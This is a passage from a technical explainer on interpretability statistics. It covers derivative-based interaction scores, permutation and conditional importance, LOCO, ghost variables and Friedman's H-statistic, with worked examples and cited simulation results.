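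Two features can interact even if their mixed derivative is zero at some points or on average. For x2²·x3, the mixed derivative is 2·x2, which is zero at x2 = 0 and averages to zero over standard normal data, although its root mean square is 2. Pizarroso Gonzalo interprets a positive mean as synergy, a negative mean as antagonism and a mean near zero as little or no interaction. The last interpretation is wrong for this function, so the root mean square, which he also reports, is the safer test.

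In an early application, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek extended the partial derivatives method to pairs of inputs in *Two-way interaction of input variables in the sensitivity analysis* (2006). They again studied the density of trout redds, using 10 habitat characteristics, which form 45 pairs. According to Pizarroso Gonzalo, they used the mean absolute mixed derivative and found contributions that the first derivatives had not clearly separated. As with the earlier trout comparison, nobody knows the true interactions.

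Like the additive test, the mixed derivative depends on the scale of the output. For positive features, taking logarithms turns x1·x2 into a sum. *Interactions and computer experiments* notes that this can remove some product interactions, but not interactions from functions defined piece by piece. Pizarroso Gonzalo describes a measure by Alfaya and colleagues (2023) that detects only interactions that no rescaling would remove. Their formula contains third derivatives but simplifies to the mixed derivative of the logarithm of the ratio of the two slopes. For x1·x2, the slopes are x2 and x1, and log(x2/x1) = log x2 − log x1 is additive, so the measure is zero. The measure fails wherever either slope is zero, a serious restriction for effects that change direction.

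### Integrated Hessians

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of a function. At a single point it can miss interactions because of saturation, just as the slope can miss main effects. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore apply integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution to feature i, and the second explains that attribution in terms of feature j. For two different features, the result is

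Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)·(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + s·t·(x − b)) ds dt

The cell for a feature with itself is the feature's integrated gradient minus its cells with the other features, so all the cells add up to the change in output.

In the running example with a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative of x2 and x3 is 1 and the double integral of s·t is 1/4. The cells at (1, 2, 3) are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
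|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

They sum to 8, as they should. But Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal cells as main effects, and x2 and x3 have no main effects under the functional ANOVA definition used earlier. The method puts half of the interaction, 3 out of 6, on the diagonal. It correctly identifies which pair interacts, but its diagonal isn't comparable with main effects from other methods.

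Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Integrated Hessians with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The output and the integrated gradients are the same whether both features are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians distinguish the two cases because, when both features are on, a negative interaction offsets their positive effects. The ordinary Hessian is zero at all four data points, where the network is saturated.

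They also tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with 10 independent features and 20 interacting pairs, using five kinds of interaction. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked interactions, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error grew. They report that Integrated Hessians outperformed all four alternatives, including Neural Interaction Detection, on every kind of interaction, but a figure caption in the paper lists an approximate Shapley interaction index as an exception. The speed advantage is clearer, although Integrated Hessians were slower than existing methods when there were few features. They estimated that with 500 features, the Shapley approximation would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions.

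### Smoothing ReLU networks

Networks with ReLUs are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The features in relu(x1 + x2) interact, but the mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the kink at x1 + x2 = 0 and undefined on it. First derivatives can also be undefined, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that path methods may be undefined for such networks. For example, the straight path from a baseline of zero to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink of max(x1, x2) at x1 = x2, where the gradient doesn't exist.

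For the second derivatives, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(β·z))

without retraining the network. A larger β gives a closer match to the ReLU, while a smaller β gives smoother slopes, so the integrals need fewer points.

Changing β can change a global interaction score considerably. The second derivative of softplus is a narrow bump around the kink, which becomes taller and thinner as β grows but always has an area of 1. For relu(x1 + x2) with standard normal features, the mean absolute mixed derivative is about 0.28 at both β = 10 and β = 100, but the root mean square rises from about 0.7 to 2.2 and keeps growing with β. The mean absolute value is therefore the better summary for smoothed ReLU networks.

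Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, use softplus and mostly mean absolute values. They give each feature four scores: impact (the mean absolute slope), volatility (the variance of the slope), non-linearity (the mean absolute second derivative with respect to the feature itself) and interaction (the sum of its mean absolute mixed derivatives). For the running example, these are:

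| | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns resolve the ambiguity in the NeuralSens rule by showing that the slope of x2 varies because of an interaction, not a curve. These values are for the untransformed features. Najafi and colleagues also convert each feature to ranks between 0 and 1 before the analysis, and if the derivatives are taken with respect to those ranks, even the linear term 2·x1 becomes a curve.

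Najafi and colleagues simulated loan data in which one pair of features was designed to interact. A network with an R² of 0.99 showed a strong interaction only for that pair, while the scores from a smaller network with an R² of 0.25 did not match the features' true roles. They concede that computing the full Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of features at every data point, can be infeasible for models with many inputs, such as image networks.

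### Saturated outputs, trees and categories

A classifier's output probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. With a logistic output, the slope of the probability with respect to the score that enters the logistic function is about 250 times smaller at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5. A global average of slopes would therefore mostly describe the uncertain cases. Najafi and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the score before it is converted to a probability.

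Decision trees and random forests are harder to handle. Their predictions are constant between splits and jump at the splits, so every slope is zero or undefined, and they have no activation function to smooth. Categorical features cause a related problem even in smooth networks. A derivative with respect to a 0/1 indicator for "Tuesday" describes the effect of a slight increase in the indicator, which can only be 0 or 1 in real data, and integrated gradients use derivatives at values in between.

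In these cases, analysts can use differences instead of derivatives. For one binary feature, this is the prediction with the feature on minus the prediction with it off. For a pair, the counterpart of the mixed derivative is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the network that responds when exactly one feature is on. For numerical features in a tree, the analyst has to choose how large a step to take, and a step too short to cross a split will show no effect.

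## Importance from permuting or removing a feature

An analyst can estimate a feature's importance by destroying the information in it and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. This requires only the predictions and some data with known outcomes, so it works for neural networks, proprietary models and decision trees, for which derivatives are of little use. The approach spread with random forests, alongside another score that takes less computation and is based on how the trees are grown.

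### Impurity importance in random forests

In a random forest, each tree trains on a random sample of the rows and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) measures the importance of variables using estimates from inside the forest.

A tree grows by repeatedly splitting a group of rows in two so that the outcomes within each part become more alike. For classification, the Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. It equals 2·p·(1 − p) when a share p of the rows belongs to one of two classes. A group of 5 sick and 5 healthy patients has an impurity of 0.5. If a split on age gives one part with 4 sick and 1 healthy and another with 1 sick and 4 healthy, each part has an impurity of 0.32, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.18. Impurity importance adds up these reductions over all splits on a feature, with more weight for splits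 that affect more rows, and averages the result over the trees. Regression forests use the variance of the outcome instead of the Gini impurity. The score takes almost no extra computation because training already computes the reductions.

This measure favours features with many possible values. A feature with two categories allows one split, while a feature with 20 unordered categories allows 524,287, so the search has far more chances to find a split that fits noise. The reduction from such a split still counts as importance because it is calculated on the same rows that the tree used to choose the split.

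Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using 120 rows, a random yes-or-no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. Permutation importance correctly averaged close to zero for all five, but it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, which could therefore look important by chance in a single data set. Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, which chooses splits by statistical tests and draws its samples without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, instead correct the impurity score, and report that the corrected version is almost as fast to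 compute as the original.

### Permutation importance

To calculate the permutation importance of feature j, the analyst

1. runs the fitted model on a data set and records its average loss, such as the squared error;
2. shuffles the values of feature j among the rows and leaves everything else in place;
3. runs the same model on the shuffled data and records the loss again;
4. subtracts the original loss from the new one.

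As a formula, with π for the shuffle, L for the loss and n for the number of rows,

PI(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j taken from row π(i))) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

The choice of data matters when a model has memorised noise. Shuffling a memorised column raises the error on the training rows but should make little difference on new ones. Each tree in a random forest is trained without some of the rows, and Breiman's version shuffles these left-out rows tree by tree. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model, so their score works for any model. They also prove that training data can suffice if the class of candidate models is not too complex for the sample size.

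The importance score also depends on the choice of loss. If shuffling a feature lowers a predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, but a loss based on probabilities changes.

One shuffle gives a noisy result, so analysts usually average several. To estimate model reliance, Fisher and colleagues instead combine each row with the feature value of every other row. This removes the randomness of shuffling but takes 999,000 predictions per feature for 1,000 rows. A version that needs fewer predictions splits the data in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. Both versions avoid giving a row its own value back, which sometimes happens in an ordinary shuffle and makes the score slightly too small.

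### Why the running example scores 8, 2 and 2

Suppose the outcome is 2·x1 + x2·x3 plus independent noise, and the model has learned the function perfectly. Shuffling replaces x1 with x1′, an independent draw from the same distribution. The noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after the shuffle, so the score is the average squared change in the prediction:

x1: E[(2·x1 − 2·x1′)²] = 4·(1 + 1) = 8

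x2: E[(x2·x3 − x2′·x3)²] = (1 + 1)·1 = 2

By symmetry, x3 also scores 2. The three scores are twice the conditional importances of 4, 1 and 1. With the other features held fixed, the original and shuffled predictions are independent draws from one distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. Half of each score is the variance the feature explained, and the shuffled values add the other half because the model uses them as if they were informative.

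Delicado and Peña (2019), in *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, object to this added noise. If the values of x1 were lost, it would be better to replace them all with its mean of zero, which raises the error by only 4. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking here, but an analyst should halve permutation scores before comparing them with other scores.

The ratio that Fisher and colleagues use for model reliance also depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 1, the ratios are 9, 3 and 3. With a noise variance of 4, they fall to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, although the model is the same. The difference, which they allow as an alternative, stays at 8, 2 and 2.

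### Impossible rows

Shuffling a feature is harder to defend when it is correlated with others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for those rows depend on how it extrapolates, but the importance score still includes them in its average.

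Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniform between 0 and 1, and only x1 and x2 depended on each other. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation score is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. The first five features have the same weight and variance, so they should tie.

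Random forests, neural networks and linear models trained on 2,000 rows all ranked the features correctly when x1 and x2 were independent. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. In a variant where x1 and x2 had weights of only 0.8, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak. The error also shrank when the correlation was strong, but x1 and x2 still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

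A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Near the data, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on x2. In the empty corner where x1 was high and x2 was low, some trees predicted from the nearest rows with high x1 and others from the nearest rows with low x2, so the forest's average changed with x2. Shuffling moved many rows into that corner. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions in the empty corners varied greatly from one trained network to the next, and these fluctuations also count as importance.

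Extrapolation only partly explains why x1 and x2 both rose in the larger simulation. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features have a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already found that correlated features are favored while trees grow and gain a further advantage from the shuffling.

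### Conditional permutation

The remedy that Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008 is to shuffle a feature conditionally on the others. In the example with sex and pregnancy, one would shuffle pregnancy status among the women only. With many continuous features, hardly any two rows match, so the analyst needs a model of how the feature depends on the rest. A simple version has four steps:

1. Train a regression that predicts feature j from the other features.
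2. Record the residual for each row, which is the actual value minus the predicted one.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions, which gives new values for feature j.
4. Run the original model on the new rows and calculate the rise in loss.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, note that this works if the residuals are independent of the other features. That is true for jointly normal data but not in general. For instance, if the spread of incomes grows with age, the procedure will give some young people the income deviations of older ones.

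The conditional score measures how much the fitted model gains from information that only this feature supplies. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, make a threshold in the random-forest version adjustable, so users can make the score more conditional or more marginal. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose a conditional form of model reliance. Their coauthors include Rudin, who helped introduce the unrestricted form.

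### Retraining without the feature

Leave one covariate out (LOCO) avoids artificial rows. The analyst deletes the feature's column, trains a new model on the remaining columns, and subtracts the full model's error from the new model's error. If each model is the best possible predictor given its features, this difference is the conditional importance defined earlier, so the LOCO scores in the running example are 4, 1 and 1.

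LOCO suits the earlier decision about whether to switch off a sensor, because the firm would presumably retrain its model afterwards. It is less suitable for auditing one particular model, because it compares two models that share only their learning algorithm. Fisher and colleagues therefore call it "algorithm reliance". LOCO also requires training a new model for every feature, and random differences between training runs can hide a small effect.

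A variant shuffles the feature and then retrains the model. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled column but has the same number of inputs as the old one, which makes the two easier to compare statistically. Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bike rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after retraining, probably because other weather and calendar columns contain much of the same information.

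In their ten-feature simulation, conditional permutation and the retraining methods ranked the features in the same order. They placed x1 and x2 below x3, x4 and x5 instead of restoring the tie among all five, because x1 and x2 are correlated and each can partly replace the other. For anyone who wants to recover the coefficients, this ranking is as wrong as the ordinary permutation ranking, which errs in the opposite direction.

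### Ghost variables

Delicado and Peña propose a method between shuffling a feature and retraining the model without it. They replace the feature with its ghost variable, which is its prediction from the other features, and average the squared change in the model's output. This takes one extra regression per feature but no retraining of the original model. The score measures how much the predictions would change if the feature were missing and had to be estimated from the others.

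For linear models, replacing a feature with its ghost is equivalent to removing it. Delicado and Peña also show that the LOCO score on the training data, multiplied by the number of rows and divided by the estimated noise variance, equals the F-statistic for testing whether the feature's coefficient is zero.

The equivalence does not hold for curved effects. Suppose the model is x² and no other feature helps to predict x. The ghost is zero in every row and the score is 3, but the LOCO score, which equals the variance of x², is only 2. A ghost can also be an unrealistic value. If 5% of the women in a data set are pregnant, the ghost for a woman's pregnancy status might be 0.05.

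### A proxy for x2

Suppose the data for the running example contain a fourth feature, Q, which does not appear in the function but has correlation r with x2. Q might be a sensor that measures nearly the same thing as x2. All four features are jointly normal with variance 1, and x1 and x3 remain independent of everything else.

The best guess of x2 from the other features is r·Q, which leaves a residual variance of 1 − r². Without x2, a retrained model would use r·Q·x3 in place of x2·x3, and its error would rise by 1 − r² instead of 1. Removing Q costs nothing as long as x2 is available. If the model is the true function, the scores are:

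| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Q | x2 when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 8 | 2·(1 − r²) | 2 | 0 | 0.38 |
| LOCO | 4 | 1 − r² | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Ghost variable | 4 | 1 − r² | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

With a correlation of 0.9, x2 loses 81% of its conditional importance even though the function is unchanged. The low score is correct for deciding whether to keep paying for x2, but badly misleading as a measure of the strength of x2's effect. Removing x2 and Q together gives the full importance of 1, which neither individual score shows. Hooker and Mentch consider joint removal followed by retraining the most reliable check they know of.

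In the table, the conditional permutation scores are also exactly twice the LOCO scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this holds for the best possible predictor under squared error. The reason is the same as for the ordinary permutation scores, except that the two predictions are now independent draws given the other features, so their expected squared difference is twice the conditional variance. Du and colleagues include the correcting factor of 1/2 in their definition. Apart from the factor of 2, conditional permutation and LOCO estimate the same population importance. Some textbooks separate them because only LOCO retrains the model, a distinction that matters when explaining one fitted model.

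### Conditional or marginal independence

A feature is marginally independent of the outcome if knowing it alone tells us nothing about the outcome, and conditionally independent if it tells us nothing more once we know the other features. Conditional permutation and LOCO concern conditional independence. Ordinary permutation seems as if it should concern marginal independence, because it breaks the feature's link with both the outcome and the other features, and Ewald and colleagues linked the two in their 2024 guide.

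Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove otherwise for the best possible predictor, provided that the noise is additive and independent of the features. This predictor does not use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature changes nothing. In the proxy case, if the outcome were x2 plus noise, Q would be correlated with the outcome but score zero. Conversely, in the earlier example with two coins, each coin is marginally independent of the outcome, yet shuffling one reduces the best predictor's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

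This result may reassure users of fitted models too much. Take a model that has learned to use the average of x2 and Q in place of x2:

g = 2·x1 + ½·(x2 + Q)·x3

With r = 0.9, its mean squared error is only 0.05 above that of the true function. But its ordinary permutation scores are 0.55 for x2 and 0.45 for Q, so the two features look almost equally important. The theorem helps in practice only if the fitted model stops using irrelevant features as the amount of data grows, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues explicitly assume.

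Conditional permutation still gives Q a score of exactly zero in g. If Q adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, replacing it with a fresh draw given those features leaves the joint distribution of all features and the outcome unchanged, so the expected loss of any fixed model on new data stays the same. An irrelevant feature gets a score near zero if either the model doesn't use it or the new draws are realistic, which statisticians call double robustness. This is a strong reason to prefer the conditional score for scientific discovery.

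The usual t-test for whether a score differs from zero fails for both kinds of permutation and for LOCO, because the variance of the estimated score vanishes along with the score. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) offer a test that works with any trained model. They resample the feature once from a prediction based on the other features, and once from a prediction that also uses the outcome. If the feature is irrelevant, the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so the model's losses on the two versions follow the same distribution. A standard paired test then gives a p-value without a separate test set. The p-values are exactly valid only if the two prediction functions are known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them.

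### Decorrelated and disentangled importance

To undo the drop in x2's LOCO score caused by its proxy, Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed dividing a feature's score by the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. For x2, this gives (1 − r²)/(1 − r²) = 1 for any r below 1, and the scores for x1, x2, x3 and Q return to 4, 1, 1 and 0. But the corrected score is unstable when r is close to 1, because the division multiplies any error in the LOCO estimate by about 5 at r = 0.9 and by about 50 at r = 0.99.

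Du and colleagues attribute shared information to all the features that carry it. Their method, disentangled feature importance, converts the features into independent latent variables, measures the importance of each latent variable, and divides it among the original features according to how strongly each is tied to that variable. For linear models with normal features, this reproduces a division of explained variance that Genizi published in 1993. If the outcome is x2 plus noise and Q is the only other feature, x2 receives 1 − r²/2 and Q receives r²/2, or 0.595 and 0.405 when r = 0.9. The Shapley target defined earlier gives the same split when these are the only two features.

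Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to this score, as they do to the Shapley target, since Q gets 0.405 although it adds nothing to x2. Du and colleagues intend their score to show which of several correlated measurements carry the signal, and do not recommend it for selecting features. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out that high scores for correlated genetic markers may help geneticists locate the relevant variant, so whether they count as bias depends on the application. But most users who see 0.405 for Q will assume that the outcome depends on it, so reporting a conditional score alongside seems wise.

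Correlation can also distort a model during training, before anyone calculates a score. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to X1 + X2 plus noise, with three further features that had no effect. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. The three irrelevant features received the highest impurity importance because each has a correlation of 0.92 with the sum X1 + X2, compared with 0.87 for X1 and X2. A tree that splits on one feature at a time therefore does better with an irrelevant one. When all pairs had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation with the sum was 0.84 for the irrelevant features and 0.95 for X1 and X2, and X1 and X2 received the highest importance.

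Fröhlich and colleagues reweight the rows at each node of a tree so that the feature being considered is roughly independent of the others. Rows with unusual combinations, such as a high X1 with low values of the other features, count for more. If a few such rows dominate, the splits become unreliable, so a setting limits how uneven the weights can be. Stronger reweighting helps the importance scores separate true features from irrelevant ones but lowers predictive accuracy. In their simulations, the scores improved consistently while accuracy on data like the training data stayed similar. Because the method changes how the forest grows, it can't explain a forest that is already in use.

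## Partial dependence and Friedman's H-statistic

Partial dependence is a model's average prediction with some features held at chosen values. Computing it doesn't require known outcomes, unlike permutation importance and LOCO, which measure a rise in prediction error. Analysts mostly use partial dependence for plots, but the spread of a partial dependence curve can also serve as an importance score, and the shape of a joint surface as an interaction score.

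### The spread of the curve

Greenwell and colleagues score a feature by how far its partial dependence curve is from flat. For a continuous feature, the score is the standard deviation of the curve over the feature's distinct values. For a categorical feature, it is the highest partial dependence value minus the lowest, divided by four, which roughly estimates a standard deviation. In a linear model whose features are independent and uniform over the same range, the scores are proportional to the absolute coefficients. The method also works for stacked ensembles, which combine several models and have no single set of weights or splits to inspect.

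They tested it on a standard benchmark with ten independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, of which only five matter:

Y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

A neural network with eight hidden units, trained on 500 rows, reached a cross-validated R² of 0.94. The partial dependence score ranked the five relevant features first. Garson's algorithm ranked the irrelevant x8 above x5, and the connection-weight score ranked the irrelevant x10 above x2.

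In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, because the curves for x2 and x3 are flat. Yet removing x2 or x3 would reduce the variance the model explains by a fifth. The benchmark does not reveal this problem, because its interacting features, x1 and x2, are never negative, so their effects do not cancel in the average. By hand calculation, the main effects of x1 and x2 each have a variance of about 4.7, more than twice that of x5.

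Greenwell and colleagues extend the score to pairs. They fix x3 at one value, calculate the spread of the joint surface along x2, and repeat this for every value of x3. The standard deviation of these spreads measures how much the importance of x2 depends on x3. They then swap the features and average the two results. In the running example, the spread along x2 is |x3|, whose standard deviation is about 0.60. Swapping the features gives the same result, so the pair scores 0.60. The other two pairs score zero, which is the right ranking.

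This version compares only the sizes of effects, so it misses an interaction that reverses an effect without changing its size. In the earlier example with two coins, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one shows heads, changing the first coin from tails to heads moves the prediction from 0 to 1 if the second shows tails, and from 1 to 0 if it shows heads. The spread is the same in both cases, so the pair scores zero.

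### Friedman and Popescu's definition

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu compare the joint surface directly with the two single-feature curves. For features j and k, the analyst

1. calculates the joint partial dependence F_jk and the curves F_j and F_k at the feature values of every row;
2. centres all three by subtracting their means over the data;
3. subtracts both curves from the surface, squares the difference and sums over the rows;
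4. divides by the sum of the squared surface.

As a formula,

H²(j,k) = Σᵢ [F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_k(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

With independent features, this is the share of the surface's variance that comes from the interaction, so it lies between 0 and 1. Friedman and Popescu plot H, the square root, which makes small values look larger. For example, an H² of 0.16 is an H of 0.4.

| Pair in the running example | Centred surface | Sum of the curves | H² | Variance of the difference |
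|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | x2·x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pair x2, x3 gets the highest possible H², 1, although it accounts for only one fifth of the variance of f. H² would still be 1 if the term were 0.01·x2·x3.

A second version measures whether a feature interacts with any other. It uses the full prediction F and the partial dependence F_rest on all features except j, again centred:

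H²(j) = Σᵢ [F(xᵢ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_rest(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ F(xᵢ)²

For x2, F_rest is 2·x1 and F_j is zero, which leaves x2·x3. Its variance is 1, and dividing that by the total of 5 gives 0.2. The result is also 0.2 for x3 and zero for x1.

Friedman and Popescu recommend starting with this version, then testing pairs that contain high-scoring features, and then testing triples. The statistic for a triple removes all single-feature and pairwise effects. In x1·x2·x3 with the same normal features, each feature scores 1 against the rest and the triple scores 1, but every pair surface is exactly flat. The pair statistic is then 0/0, and in a fitted model it would be a ratio of two tiny errors. An analyst who finds strong H²(j) values but no convincing pair should still test the triples.

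They tried the sequence on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, of which eight affected the outcome. It correctly indicated one three-way interaction and one two-way interaction, and found none for the three features with purely additive effects. But they chose the coefficients to give all eight features about equal influence, which made this an easier test than most real data would be, because of the normalisation problem described below.

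They also analysed house values in 506 neighbourhoods of the Boston area. One interaction was between the share of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centres, and values rose sharply where both were very small. The most important rule in their model uses these two features and the pupil-teacher ratio, and it covers only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. An interaction score averaged over the data can thus depend heavily on a few rows, so it is useful to look at the partial dependence surface as well.

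### Cost in model calls

Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average over n rows, and the H-statistic formula needs up to n points. *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of 2n² predictions for a pair of features and 3n² for one feature against all others. Counting the terms in the formulas suggests that these figures are reversed, because a pair needs three averaged functions (3n² predictions), while one feature against all others needs two (2n²) plus n ordinary predictions.

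With 1,000 rows, one pair of features takes about 3 million predictions. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, which take about 1.3 billion predictions in total even if an analyst reuses the single-feature curves. Using a sample of the rows reduces the number of predictions but makes the statistic unstable, according to *Feature Interaction*.

### Testing against models without interactions

A flexible model fits some noise, so H² is rarely exactly zero even when the true function has no interactions. Friedman and Popescu estimate how large it would be by chance:

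1. Fit an additive model to the data, for example with trees that make only one split each.
2. Create an artificial outcome for each row from the additive prediction plus the residual of a randomly chosen row, using every residual once.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data with the original settings.
4. Calculate H for the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and compare the original H with the results.

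For a two-class outcome, step 2 draws each label at random using the additive model's predicted probability. The features keep their original values throughout, so any false interactions caused by their correlations should also appear in the null distribution.

According to *Feature Interaction*, the test requires adjusting the model so that it has no interaction, which is impossible for some model types. Friedman and Popescu's version is less demanding, because step 1 can use any technique for fitting additive models. Step 3 is harder to satisfy because it requires retraining the model, so an analyst who can only query a proprietary model cannot run the test.

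The test also requires a lot of computation when there are many pairs. If the p-value is based on the rank of the original H among the results from B retrained models, it cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). Friedman and Popescu used ten retrained models in their examples, so a rank-based p-value could not have been below 0.09, but they compared H with the null mean and standard deviation instead. Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three interactions among 1,225 pairs, after a strict correction for multiple tests, would take about 63,000 retrained models, or roughly five days on one graphics processor.

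### How normalisation reverses rankings

If M is the variance of the two main effects in a joint surface and Δ is the variance of the interaction, then, with independent features,

H² = Δ / (M + Δ)

Strong main effects lower the ratio, and weak ones raise it. Gao and Sun prove that a weaker interaction outranks a stronger one exactly when its ratio M/Δ is smaller. They give the example

f = 10·x1 + x1·x2 + ε·x3·x4

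where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and ε is tiny. The interaction between x1 and x2 has H² = 1/101, about 0.01. The pair x3, x4 has H² = 1 for any ε other than zero. More training data might shrink a spurious term like ε·x3·x4 towards zero, but the ranking would remain wrong until the term vanished completely.

Shifting the features changes H² too. For x2·x3 with means of 0 and variances of 1, H² is 1. If both means are 3, the product also contains main effects with a total variance of 18, so H² falls to 1/19, about 0.05, even though the formula and its mixed derivative are the same. Quantities such as age, income and distance are always positive, so a product of two of them often has a low H².

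This probably explains a surprising result that Greenwell and colleagues got with boosted trees, which add many small trees one after another. On the benchmark with the sine term, H ranked two pairs of irrelevant features, x8 with x9 and x7 with x10, above x1 with x2, the only real interaction. Their own pair score ranked x1 with x2 first. For the true function, a hand calculation gives x1 and x2 an H² of only 0.16, because most of the variance of the sine term is in the main effects. Two irrelevant features have almost no main effects, so a little fitted noise can easily give them a higher H².

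Friedman and Popescu anticipated part of the problem, noting that their pair statistic can pick out interactions with little influence on the predictions. They suggest using the variance of the whole model as the denominator when only influential interactions matter. This gives 1/5 for x2 and x3 in the running example. Gao and Sun drop the denominator and use Δ. Both versions rank the pairs within one model identically, because the total variance is the same for every pair. The share of total variance is easier to compare between models, while the square root of Δ is in the units of the prediction.

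Friedman and Popescu also advise testing only features that are important in the model, which would have excluded the false pairs in the boosted-tree example. The result of this screening depends on the importance score used. In the running example, screening by the spread of the partial dependence curve would remove x2 and x3 before testing, whereas screening by permutation importance would keep both.

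### Surfaces where there are no data

The joint surface averages predictions over combinations of feature values that may never occur, so it has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider, 2026) uses a small neural network to predict how quickly snow albedo (the share of sunlight that snow reflects) changes, from the current albedo, air temperature, snowfall and the height of the sun. A complete joint surface for temperature and snowfall would include heavy snowfall at 10 °C. The training data can hardly include such days, so that part of the surface would reflect how the network extrapolates.

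H² can even stop being a share when features are correlated. Take f = (x1 − x2)², where both features are standard normal with correlation r. The curves are x1² and x2² plus constants, and the difference between the surface and the curves is −2·x1·x2 plus a constant. Over the data, the variance of this difference is 4·(1 + r²), and the variance of the surface is 8·(1 − r)², so

H² = (1 + r²) / (2·(1 − r)²)

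H² is 0.5 for independent features and 90.5 for r = 0.9. The function is the same, but when the correlation is high, x1 − x2 is close to zero in nearly every row, so the surface hardly varies over the data while the curves vary as much as before. Gao and Sun avoid values above 1 by computing the surface on a grid and weighting its cells as if the features were independent. H² would stay near 0.5 on such a grid, but the grid would include many combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data.

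Correlation also affects what the model learns. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal, a model can use x1·x2 in place of x1² with little loss of accuracy. H² will then correctly show an interaction in the model, even though the true relation has none. For models built from rules, *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) warns that a rule with several features may only reflect the main effects of correlated features. To discourage this, Friedman and Popescu favour repeated splits on the same feature as a tree grows. They recommend making this preference as strong as possible without reducing accuracy on held-out data.

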